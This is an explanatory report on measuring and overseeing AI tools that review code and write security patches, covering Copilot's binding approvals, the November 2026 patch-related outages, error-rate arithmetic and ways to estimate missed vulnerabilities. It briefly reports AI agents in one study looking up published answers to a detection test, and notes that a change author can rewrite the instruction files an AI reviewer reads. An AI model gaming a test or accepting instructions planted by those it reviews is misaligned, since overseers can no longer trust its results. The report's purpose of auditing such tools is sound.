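# Auditing, logging and rollback for AI tools in code review and security patching

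## What AI tools do in code review and patching, and how mistakes cause harm

In AI code review, an AI model reads a proposed edit to a program and comments on it before the edit goes into use. Security patching means repairing vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that an attacker could misuse. The edit that repairs a vulnerability is called a patch. AI tools now do part of both jobs. They search code for vulnerabilities, sort reports by urgency, write patches and review patches that people or other tools wrote. Since September 2026, GitHub, a platform where many teams store and discuss their code, has also allowed its AI assistant, Copilot, to give approvals that count.

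The process these tools enter is older than they are, and it is easiest to see by following one vulnerability through it.

### From a report to a released fix

An online shop might let customers download their invoices from web addresses that each end in a number. If the shop's code checks that a visitor has logged in but not whose invoice they are requesting, a customer can change the last digit and get a stranger's invoice, including the stranger's home address.

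The customer reports the flaw to the shop. An AI tool that reads the code could have reported it too. The tool's report would be a finding, which is an unconfirmed claim that a piece of code contains a vulnerability. During triage, a person or a tool confirms the problem by reproducing it, judges how bad it is and decides how soon to fix it. Most teams receive far more reports than they have time to handle. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck put the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 at 100,000, and the number that attackers were known to be using at 1,363, about one in 73. The invoice flaw still goes to the front of the queue because anyone with a browser can exploit it and it exposes personal data.

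A developer now writes the patch on a separate copy of the code (a branch), so that unfinished work cannot affect the live shop. The patch may need only two lines, one to look up the invoice's owner and one to refuse the download if the visitor is somebody else. An AI can also write the patch. On GitHub, a developer can click "Fix with Copilot" on one of Copilot's review comments and describe what to address. Copilot then adds the edit to the existing proposal or opens a new one.

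The developer submits the patch as a change, which GitHub calls a pull request because it asks the team to pull the edits into the shared code. Its page shows the old and new lines and has space for discussion. Each exact version of the change is a revision, and each revision has a hash, a string of characters computed from its contents, so altering even one character of the code produces a different hash. The hash matters because a reviewer approves only the code that was there to read, and the author can add more afterwards.

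The next step is to run the tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with what should happen. One test logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and passes only if the request is refused. Others check that the shop still does what it did before. Suppose the shop's accountants download customers' invoices every month under their own staff logins. The two-line patch would lock them out, but every test would still pass if nobody had written one for the accountants' access. Patch validation therefore has to establish that the patch closes the hole, keeps intended behaviour and adds no new flaw. AI-written patches need this validation as much as human-written ones, since some pass their tests and are still wrong.

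Next, someone approves the change. Under a rule called separation of duties, the author of a change may not be the only one to approve it. The platform can enforce this through branch protection, a set of rules that block a merge until the required approvals and test results exist. An AI tool may comment at this point or, where the team allows it, approve. Merging adds the change to the shared code from which the team builds its releases. The release comes last, when the shop's servers start running the new version. Security teams hurry to reach this step because the invoices stay exposed until then, and if the code is public, attackers can already learn from the merged patch where to look.

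### Advice and approval

A binding approval counts toward the approvals a merge needs, while an advisory review only informs people. The two can look much alike, so a team that wants to know how much it has delegated to a tool should first check which one the tool gives.

Copilot's reviews are advisory unless an administrator decides otherwise. A reviewer on GitHub can comment, approve or request changes, and by default Copilot only comments, usually in under 30 seconds. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment alone does not count toward a merge. Copilot can now also submit an approval that satisfies the platform's required-approvals rule, but this ability is off by default.

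Administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. Enterprise administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation. An organisation's administrators can turn approvals on for all repositories (a repository is one project's code and its history), turn them on for chosen ones, leave the decision to each repository's administrators, or turn them off. A repository's administrators can choose the file paths that Copilot may approve. The shop could let Copilot approve edits to its help pages but require people to approve changes to the login and invoice code. The feature is still in public preview. Meta has also automated some approvals.

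GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval when new commits (saved sets of edits) arrive, as it would a human reviewer's. In the invoice case, the author might notice the accountants' trouble after approval and add a third line that exempts staff accounts. If that line, which the old approval didn't cover, defines staff too broadly, it reopens the hole.

Copilot does not review a new revision automatically unless the team has set automatic reviews to include new pushes. This gap is harmless when approval is binding, because the new revision has no approval until it is reviewed. It is more of a concern when the review is advisory, because an earlier favourable comment may still appear beside code that Copilot has not reviewed.

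Teams can write instructions for Copilot's reviews in files kept with the code, and according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads those files from the branch under review. This lets developers try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a change edit the instructions Copilot uses to review it. That matters more once Copilot's approvals count. A team that turns approvals on should leave the instruction files off the list of paths Copilot may approve, and should check that a change touching both those files and ordinary code still goes to a person.

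### False alarms and misses

A reviewing tool can flag a safe change, which is a false alarm, or clear a vulnerable one, which is a miss. For example, a team might handle 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them vulnerable, with a tool that catches 80% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Each month the tool would flag 114 changes, 16 rightly and 98 wrongly. It would clear the other 886, including four vulnerable ones.

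If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to dismiss, the team's developers and reviewers spend about 24 hours a month on the 98. The loss of attention is probably more harmful than the lost time, because people who keep opening empty warnings begin to skim and may miss some of the 16 real ones. When a false alarm leads to a patch, the team has also changed working code for no benefit and risked breaking it.

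When the tool misses a flaw, the team sees no immediate harm. The harm comes later, perhaps months later, to the customers whose invoices leak and to whoever has to clean up. A miss matters less if the tool's review is advisory, because a person still has to approve the change and may see the flaw. If the tool's approval is binding and the team requires only one, the change can be merged without anyone else looking at it. The people who tune the tool hear about false alarms every day but rarely about misses, so they will be tempted to make it flag fewer problems.

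### The November 2026 outages

Even when a tool is right about a vulnerability, the repair can do damage. Several officials and executives blamed such repairs for a run of outages in mid-November 2026. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them: Microsoft 365 email failed for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their money, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down, and Apple's iCloud and payment services failed.

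The most direct claim about what caused the outages came from the Washington Sun, whose report Stanciuc relays. Three people familiar with private talks told the paper that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes to flaws that AI models had found in their systems. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified this. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, made much the same claim publicly. A spokesperson for his team told Forlini (2026, *A failure of implementation*) that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages".

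The evidence is best for the NSA outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to security patches for a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same cause. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). Clayton did not mention AI's part in finding the flaw. At a House hearing on 18 November, administration witnesses repeatedly cited patching but did not specify that the patches were a result of AI discoveries (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*).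 Lawmakers did make that connection openly.

The accounts of the bank outages are hard to reconcile. JPMorgan Chase's spokesman attributed its problems to "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", in a statement quoted by Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, and mentioned neither a patch nor AI. The bank and Warner's office may both be right, since a patch can introduce a bug, but the bank did not make that link. It is also unclear how many banks had outages. Forlini includes Bank of America and Wells Fargo, but Bussewitz and Sweet found that Bank of America's own services were working, with delays for customers trying to transact with Chase.

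Other outages are less clearly linked to AI tools or patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, which was not necessarily a security patch. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that two cabinet secretaries gave varying explanations for the FAA's grounding of flights, and that one of them had suggested on television that AI itself might be responsible. None of the organisations called its outage an attack, and the FBI found no sign of malicious activity. Clayton also told the House committee that nothing indicated the outages were related.

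Still, the general explanation is plausible, because the volume of patching has jumped. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, against about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Stanciuc. Forlini reports that Bank of America had taken on 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of a company that sells automated attack testing, told the Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". These patches also change components that everything else depends on.

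Slower patching may not have been better. Starks quotes Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who accepted that the pace might cause more frequent outages but still called it vital. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but less so than a collapse.

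The November outages are evidence, strong for the NSA and weaker for the rest, that patching quickly is dangerous. No official or organisation said that an AI had approved the patches, and the outages don't show that one did. Forlini found it unclear what information the AI tools had given the people who approved the fixes. Amit Shah, a software executive, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If Shah is right, human approval offers little protection, because the approver lacks the information needed to refuse a patch.

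### What a team needs before it relies on such a tool

A team needs a measured error rate, a route for escalation (passing a decision from the tool to a named person with authority to make it), a record that an outsider can rely on, and the means to limit and reverse mistakes. A team can't treat these as separate measures and start with whichever is easiest.

If Copilot had approved the shop's original invoice code, the shop could count that as a miss only with a record showing that the tool cleared that revision. Measuring the tool's miss rate therefore depends on the record. Without that measurement, the administrator has to guess which file paths the tool should be allowed to approve, and the manager has to guess how many people are needed to handle the cases it passes on. A perfect log of approvals proves that the team followed its procedure, but if the tool's miss rate is unknown, the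 team still can't tell whether the procedure was any good.

Rollback depends on auditing and logging. After the patch locks out the accountants, someone has to check the log to find which revision went live. The shop can then return its servers to the previous version in minutes, which lets the accountants back in but also lets any customer read other customers' invoices again. A named person should make that choice, not the tool alone. That person needs to know what the patch fixed, what it broke and how far to trust the tool's prediction that a second patch will do better.

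## Measuring how often the tool's warnings are right

The example team's tool flags 114 changes each month, of which 98 are safe. A developer working through the list would say the tool is usually wrong, while its vendor could say it is wrong about only one safe change in ten. Both are right, because the developer counts false alarms as a share of all warnings and the vendor counts them as a share of all safe changes.

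### The formulas

A flagged change is a true positive (TP) if it is vulnerable and a false positive (FP) if it is safe. A cleared change is a false negative (FN) if it is vulnerable and a true negative (TN) if it is safe. The example team has 16 true positives, 98 false positives, 4 false negatives and 882 true negatives a month.

| Measure | Formula | Example team |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |
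| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 98 ÷ 980 = 10% |

The developer's complaint is about precision. Some studies instead report the "false discovery rate", which is one minus precision, or 86% here. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. A team can measure precision by checking only the changes the tool flagged. Recall also depends on the four vulnerable changes the tool missed, and finding those takes other methods.

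### Why a benchmark's precision does not carry over

Suppose the vendor tests the same tool on 1,000 changes, half of them vulnerable. At 80% recall the tool flags 400 of the 500 vulnerable changes, and at a 10% false-positive rate it flags 50 of the 500 safe ones. Its precision is 400 ÷ 450, or 89%. This is higher than the team's precision only because the vendor's test has one safe change for every vulnerable one, while the team has 49, and each safe change is another chance of a false alarm.

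The conversion is quicker with odds. Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives 8 for this tool, so a warning multiplies the odds that a change is vulnerable by eight. In the vendor's test the odds go from 1:1 to 8:1. In the team's code they go from 1:49 to 8:49, which is the same 14%. A published precision is therefore only useful together with the share of the test set that was vulnerable. For half of the tool's warnings to be right at 80% recall, the team would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%.

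The team knows its base rate only roughly, and the precision estimate is sensitive to it. If 1% of changes were vulnerable instead of 2%, precision would fall to about 7%. The conversion also assumes that the tool's recall and false-positive rate are the same on the team's code as in the test. They may differ, because the safe code in a test can be much harder or easier to judge than the safe code a team writes every day.

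### The Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, Amazon's cloud business (AWS) released the Deception Benchmark, a public test made of deliberately hard cases. AWS's *The state of AI for security* reports that the test has 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, and that its safe samples contain patterns that usually signal a vulnerability. For example, a web page might put a visitor's input into a database query, which looks like an opening for SQL injection (an attack that submits database commands through a form). The page is safe if the query treats the input purely as data.

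The benchmark has two kinds of scored sample. In 6,988 of them, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a small code fix. In the other 2,707, the code is the same but the deployment differs. For example, a network rule may block an attack that the code alone would allow. AWS generated samples, tested them on leading models and made them harder when the models classified them correctly. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* that AWS left out samples that models could easily classify. AWS also included 5,127 unscored samples and keeps the labels secret to make the benchmark harder to game.

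Several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's verdicts or the reasoning behind the original label. Disagreements went to an adjudicator and then, if necessary, to a person. AWS always moved samples with disputed labels to the unscored pool rather than correcting the labels, so disputes could shrink the test without adding wrong answers to it. People then checked 100 random scored samples and found no errors, which is good evidence that fewer than about 3% of the labels are wrong.

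AWS tested 12 models with two styles of prompt. Direct prompting asks the model for a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe". Proof-of-exploit prompting asks it to back a verdict of "vulnerable" with an attack that would work. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Direct: safe code flagged | Direct: vulnerable code missed | Proof of exploit: safe code flagged | Proof of exploit: vulnerable code missed |
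|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

AWS's minimum standard for production use is an error rate below 10% for both false alarms and misses, and none of the 24 combinations of model and prompt met it. With direct prompting, most models called nearly everything vulnerable. Mistral Large missed nothing, but it did about as well as a program that labels all code vulnerable. Asking for an exploit reduced false alarms but increased misses. GPT-5.4 came closest to the 10% limit on false alarms but missed a third of the vulnerable code. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same style of prompt, flagged almost six times as much safe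 code, so a team should measure again whenever its vendor changes the model.

GPT-5.4's results with proof-of-exploit prompting also show how the base rate affects precision. Its two error rates give a precision of about 87% on a test set where half the samples are vulnerable, but they would give 12% if only 2% were vulnerable, as in the example team's changes. The 12% figure is probably too low, because AWS chose its safe samples to be misleading and most of a team's safe changes are not.

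The test is also narrower than a real review, because each model got a single pass and couldn't use tools or run anything. AWS defends this as a measure of whether the model understands the code. It also argues that repeated passes won't help much with safe code, since an attack either works or fails but no comparable test shows that code is safe. That argument is good for code the model calls safe but weaker for code it flags, because a tool that tries out its own attack and drops the finding when the attack fails should raise fewer false alarms. The results are also becoming dated, as the announcement mentions OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but the table of results doesn't include it.

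### Tools that choose what to report

GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 92.5% of the safe samples in one of those tests but raised hardly any false alarms in another. In *DeepsecBench*, Ubl and Dodds (2026) had models scan 50 files from an open-source codebase as it stood just before its developers fixed a large number of vulnerabilities. People had already judged 231 findings in those files to be real. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol had a precision of 96.3% but found only 71 of the 231, a recall of 30.7%. Claude Opus 5 came second, with a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 28.1%.

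The two tests differ in that the Deception Benchmark requires a verdict on every sample, whereas a scanner can leave doubtful cases unreported. A team that buys a scanner with 96% precision will spend little time on false alarms, but it should not draw conclusions from a lack of warnings. The 96% is also less certain than it looks, because a judge model, not a person, decided whether findings outside the original 231 were real.

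Work on live software now produces results as good as these too. *SoK*, a November 2026 review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, collected the best of them. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. In October 2026, a published system using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model anyone can download, produced reports on a production codebase, and 94.5% of them proved true. The review also shows that the share of reports confirmed depends heavily on who is reporting and where. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could confirm only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while the confirmed share at wolfSSL, an encryption library, was 97%.

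Anthropic's large sample is the best documented and the most disputed. Its Mythos Preview model scanned open-source projects, and reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms did most of the assessing. Anthropic reported that 1,587 of the findings (90.6%) were valid and that 1,094 (62.4%) were in fact high or critical. The precision is therefore 91% if a warning only has to identify a real vulnerability, but 62% if the severity must also be right, as it must for a team that drops other work whenever the tool reports a serious vulnerability.

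VulnCheck doubts the higher figure, which Anthropic later put at 91.4%. Five months into the project, the public ledger of findings listed more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed vulnerabilities. Of five findings reported in curl, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. The shortage of fixes is weak evidence against the figure, because maintainers may leave correct reports unfixed. According to Lbath and colleagues, by November maintainers had fixed only a quarter of the reports that an outside firm had reviewed before sending. The withdrawals are stronger evidence against it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic has not released the details, which leaves outsiders unable to settle the matter.

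### Whole projects, fixed code and filtered alarms

Four academic studies from 2026 give more detail on where false alarms come from, though most of them used models that are now at least a generation old.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran 11 tools on whole codebases in C/C++ and Java. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Five were specialised research systems built on language models, and four were traditional static analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it. The agents had the highest recall on 265 known vulnerabilities. Codex found 60% of those in C/C++ and 64% in Java, and Claude Code found 59% and 82%. No traditional analyser found more than 15% in either language.

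The researchers then ran the tools on 24 actively maintained projects and modules, where nobody knew in advance which vulnerabilities existed. Codex issued 22 warnings in C/C++, two of them false, and 22 in Java, seven of them false. Claude Code issued 54 warnings in C/C++, 40 of them false, and 77 in Java, 63 of them false, because it tended to report suspicious code before checking whether an attacker's data could reach it. For CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, 86% of warnings in C/C++ and 77% in Java were false.

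Codex's 9% error rate in C/C++ is based on only 22 warnings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 28%. The researchers also had Codex judge the sampled warnings from all the tools, including its own, which could have biased the results in its favor. They checked 621 of its labels by hand and found 94% of them correct. The check took up to five true and five false warnings per tool and project, which should have covered nearly everything Codex reported, so self-judgement is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two agents.

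*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) describes cruder false alarms, in which models flagged comments and licence texts as errors and Python's constant for Monday as a hard-coded secret.

Rajan (2026), in *MultiVer*, tested the harder task of telling vulnerable code from the same code after its repair. The test set had 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 fixed ones. Rajan's system combined four AI agents and flagged a sample if either the security agent or the correctness agent objected. Its recall of 82.7% beat every earlier system on that benchmark, but its precision was 48.8%, slightly below the 49.5% that flagging every sample would have given. The system flagged 85% of the fixed samples, slightly more than its share of the vulnerable ones, so its warnings were no help in telling whether code had been fixed. Rajan attributes this to fixes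 that add a single validation call and leave the dangerous-looking operation in place. The 85% rate won't carry over to ordinary review, where most safe changes are not recent fixes for vulnerabilities, but it is a serious problem for a team that wants to use the same tool to check its security patches.

An AI model can also filter out another tool's false alarms. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested this on 433 alarms from a static analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent, 328 false and 105 real. The alarms concerned three common kinds of bug: null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero. Plain prompting removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms, depending on the model. The best method used static analysis to find the conditions under which the program would reach the bug, then had the model judge whether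 those conditions could ever occur. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs.

With Claude Opus 4, the filter would cut 328 false alarms to about 20 but would also discard about 13 of the 105 real bugs. With GPT-4o, it would leave about 7 false alarms and discard 26 real bugs. The filter did worst on null-pointer alarms, which were also the most common type at Tencent. Precision in the study was 83% with Claude Opus 4, but the researchers had excluded many false alarms because their records were incomplete. They estimated that more than 90% of the analyser's alarms are actually false. If one alarm in ten is real and the filter's error rates hold, precision would drop to about 62%.

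### Labelling a team's own findings

None of these figures can replace the team's own, so someone has to label the tool's findings. The labellers need a written definition of "real" before they start. A workable definition is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm in the software as the team deploys it. The labellers then give an ordinary bug its own label and don't count it as a vulnerability. In curl's case, counting the ordinary bug as real would raise the tool's score from one in five to two in five.

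A flaw that is unreachable only because of a network rule or similar setting should also have its own label, because someone may later change the setting without touching the code. A finding is correct only if it identifies the actual flaw. If the tool flags the invoice code from the earlier example for a harmless date format and overlooks the missing ownership check, the labeller should mark the finding false, even though the change is vulnerable.

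Two people should label each finding, with access to the code and the deployment settings but not to each other's answers. Neither should have written the change. At Tencent, a developer labels the alarm and writes down a reason if it is false, and a second reviewer then checks the verdict with the developer's notes in view. This is quicker, but it makes agreement between the two less informative. If the team can't label every finding, it should choose a random sample, because the findings people remember are unlikely to be typical.

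When the two labellers disagree, a more senior person decides. Some cases will stay open even then, and the team can account for them by reporting precision as a range. If the example team's labellers agree that 14 findings are real and 90 are false, and 10 remain open, precision is between 12% (14 of 114, if none of the open findings are real) and 21% (24 of 114, if all of them are). AWS could drop such cases because that only makes a benchmark smaller, but a team that drops them is measuring its tool on the easy findings.

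Labelling warnings by hand is slow. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on 355 warnings, about 25 minutes each. Another AI model could do the labelling, but when precision is low, even small labelling errors distort the measurement badly. A labeller that is right 94% of the time, on real and false findings alike, would mark about 6 of the example team's 98 false alarms as real and raise the measured precision from 14% to about 18%. A person can catch these mislabelled false alarms by rechecking all of the findings the model marks as real, which would number only about 21.

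The team also needs a rule for counting duplicates. When Li and colleagues ran CodeQL on the multimedia project gpac, it produced 6,345 warnings about null pointers, 4,827 of which came from a single coding habit that is safe. If each warning were counted separately, these would outweigh all the tool's other results. The team should group findings that share a cause and report precision per warning, because people have to read each one, and per cause, because that better shows how well the tool analyses code. It should do the same for real vulnerabilities that the tool reports several times.

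Teams should then split the results by severity, using the labellers' rating and not the tool's, and by type of vulnerability, because an average can hide large differences. Codex found 76% of the known Java flaws that let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder, but only 2 of the 11 that let an attacker run commands. A full month's 114 findings, 16 of them real, narrow the example team's overall precision only to between 9% and 22%, and a month's findings of one type will provide almost no information about precision for that type. Most teams will therefore have to pool several months of findings, provided that the tool and its model stayed the same.

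Published totals can't replace this measurement because they often count something else. The security firm Trail of Bits keeps a public tally of AI-assisted bug reports in 70 codebases. It lists 2,036 bugs as reported, 1,357 as "reported + confirmed", 213 with a fix proposed and 466 with a fix merged. The last three numbers add up to the first, so they are stages that a report passes through, and dividing 1,357 by 2,036 to get 67% does not give the share of reports that were correct. The tally also includes reports that maintainers closed during triage.

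Many teams' tools already log whether a developer dismissed each warning, but dismissal is a poor measure of whether the warning was wrong. Developers also dismiss correct warnings because a release is due, someone else owns the code, they accept the risk or they did not understand the explanation. The person dismissing the warning is often the author of the change, who benefits most from dismissing it. The developer who wrote the invoice code might reply that customers must log in first, which is true but irrelevant to the warning. The log can also record a wrong warning as useful, when a developer edits safe code just to silence the tool.

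Dismissals also get less reliable as the tool gets worse, because people tired of false alarms dismiss real findings too. If the vendor then tunes the tool on those dismissals, the tool will learn to suppress real vulnerabilities of the same kind. Tencent's practice is a sensible guard against this, since every alarm that a developer calls false goes to a second person before the team accepts that judgment.

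## Estimating how many vulnerabilities the tool misses

Nobody has a reason to reread the 886 changes that the example team's tool clears each month, so the four vulnerable ones among them stay hidden unless an attacker, a customer or another reviewer happens to find them, and some misses are never found.

The team can look for missed vulnerabilities by re-reviewing a sample of clearances (the tool's judgements that a change contains nothing to report) or by waiting for the vulnerabilities to surface. It can also estimate their number indirectly, by planting vulnerabilities or by comparing the tool's findings with those from another source. All four methods are biased, and the team should know the direction of each bias before it quotes a result.

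### Re-reviewing a random sample of clearances

Each month the team draws a random sample of clearances and has people review them from scratch. If they re-review 200 of the 886, each miss they find represents about 4.4 misses (886 ÷ 200) in the whole month. Recall is the 16 vulnerabilities the tool found, divided by those 16 plus the estimated misses.

Because there are only four misses to find, a sample of 200 cleared changes will contain none of them about 36% of the time, and the team would then estimate recall at 100%. Finding one miss would give an estimate of 78%, and finding two would give 64%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would need to re-review about 466 changes, more than half of everything the tool cleared.

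A sample with no misses still puts an upper limit on the likely number of misses overall. If the 886 clearances contained 12 misses, a random sample of 200 would include at least one more than 95% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that there are 11 or fewer. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides three by the sample size to get the highest plausible rate. Here it gives 1.5%, or 13 misses, which is slightly too high because it ignores that the team has read almost a quarter of the clearances. With 11 misses, recall would be 16 out of 27, or 59%. After 100 hours of review, at half an hour per change, the team still could not rule out that the tool misses two in five vulnerabilities.

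Pooling several months of re-reviews makes the estimate more precise. Over six months, the team would re-review 1,200 of 5,316 clearances. If it found five misses, it would estimate 22 misses in all and a recall of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 67% to 91%. The method used to calculate the interval produces a range that contains the true value at least 95 times in 100.

The team can also learn more from 200 reviews by concentrating on risky code. Suppose 100 of the 886 clearances touch logins, payments or file uploads, and three of the four misses are among them. If the team re-reviews all 100, plus another 100 drawn at random from the other 786, it is certain to examine three of the misses. In its estimate, the team counts a miss from the risky group once and a miss from the rest 7.86 times, because it read one in 7.86 of those changes. Without these weights, a team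 that found three misses in 200 reviews would wrongly estimate 13 for the month.

The drawback is weaker assurance about everything else. If the team samples 100 of the other 786 and finds no misses, there could still be up to about 21 among them. If the team is wrong about where the risk lies and all four misses are in ordinary files, its chance of finding none rises from 36% to 58%.

All these figures assume that the re-reviewers catch every vulnerability in the changes they read. If they catch only 60%, finding none in a random sample of 200 changes is compatible with about 20 misses, and recall could be as low as 44%. If they instead wrongly flag two safe changes in the sample as vulnerable, the team's estimate will include about nine nonexistent misses in addition to the four real ones.

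A standard correction for imperfect judges is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies to an AI judge's verdicts:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable changes that the reviewers catch, and specificity is the share of safe changes that they pass. Suppose reviewers with 60% sensitivity call 1% of the sampled clearances vulnerable. The true rate is 0.84% if their specificity is 99.5%, but zero if it is 99%. No team knows its reviewers' specificity to half a percentage point, so the formula is of little use unless a second person confirms every supposed miss. Specificity is then close to 100%, and the team only has to divide the number of confirmed misses by sensitivity. With 60% sensitivity, the 22 misses in the six-month example would become 37, and recall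 would fall from 81% to 72%.

To measure sensitivity, the team can slip changes it knows to be vulnerable into the set under review. It should also mix in some that the tool flagged, because reviewers who know that the tool cleared every change may read less carefully. As a further check, the team can have two people review each change and record what each of them found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that knowing which defects both inspectors found should make the estimate more precise.

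### Planting known vulnerabilities

The team can test the tool on known vulnerabilities instead of searching for unknown misses. Someone who does not run the tool prepares changes that each contain one flaw, submits them for review and counts how many the tool flags for the right reason. The online shop described earlier might submit a change that deletes the ownership check from its receipts page, creating a flaw similar to the one in its invoice code.

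If the tool catches 40 of 50 planted flaws, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If it also found 16 real vulnerabilities that month, this interval suggests it missed between two and eight. With 200 planted flaws and the same recall, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%, so halving its width takes about four times as many planted flaws.

The bigger concern is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, traces the method to an early proposal by Mills and cites an objection from Musa and colleagues that seeded defects are much easier to find. If that is true of the flaws a team plants, its recall estimate will be too high.

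Li and colleagues found that the C/C++ and Java vulnerabilities that coding agents missed tended to be in larger files. In one case, Codex and Claude Code both overlooked a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because they did not identify the project's own function for allocating memory. Supplying a list of such functions raised Codex's recall on memory leaks from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. Testing a tool with flaws planted in short files that call only standard functions will therefore underestimate how many real vulnerabilities it misses.

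The best flaws to plant are real ones that the team brings back by undoing their fixes. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale with an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, using the vulnerabilities that its developers disclosed afterwards as the answer key. The study began with nine such cases, too few to distinguish a tool that finds 40% from one that finds 55%. Three later releases brought the total to 64. Anthropic's open-source scanning tool, running Claude Opus 4.8, found none of the first nine but 15 of the 64. The researchers' own tool did best with 33 (52%), though the 95% interval is still 40% to 63%.

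Old public flaws are an imperfect test because the tool may already have information about them. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary tests, some agents went online and found the published reports of the vulnerabilities they were supposed to detect. The researchers then told the agents not to browse. Cutting off network access is safer than an instruction, and flaws from the team's own private history are better still, because a model is unlikely to have had them in its training data.

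Each change should contain only one planted flaw, because models tend to stop after finding a few. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but 46% in files with nine. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues called this "count bias" and built a benchmark of 20,000 files to measure it. The test prompt should also match the one the tool gets in everyday use. Neef and colleagues found that naming the type of vulnerability generally improved detection, so a test prompt that names the planted type will overstate recall.

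A planted flaw that reaches customers is a real vulnerability, so the safest place to plant flaws is a private copy of the repository where the tool has its usual settings but nobody can build or publish a release. One named person records the hash of every planted revision, and the release system blocks any build whose history contains one. That check won't catch a flaw that someone copies by hand into a new change, so the same person should also close and delete each planted change as soon as the tool has reviewed it. File names and comments must not mark a change as a test, since the tool reads them too.

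### Comparing two independent reviews

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. Software teams can do the same with two reviews of the same code. Suppose the example team's tool finds 16 vulnerabilities in a month's changes, a separate reviewer finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The tool caught eight of the reviewer's 10, which suggests that it catches 80% of everything. If 16 is 80%, the total is 20. The formula, known as Lincoln-Petersen, is

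total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = (16 × 10) ÷ 8 = 20

The two reviews found 18 different vulnerabilities between them and missed an estimated two more. The estimate is rough because it depends on eight matches out of 10, which gives a 95% interval of 49% to 94% for the match rate. The total could plausibly be anywhere from the 18 already found to 33.

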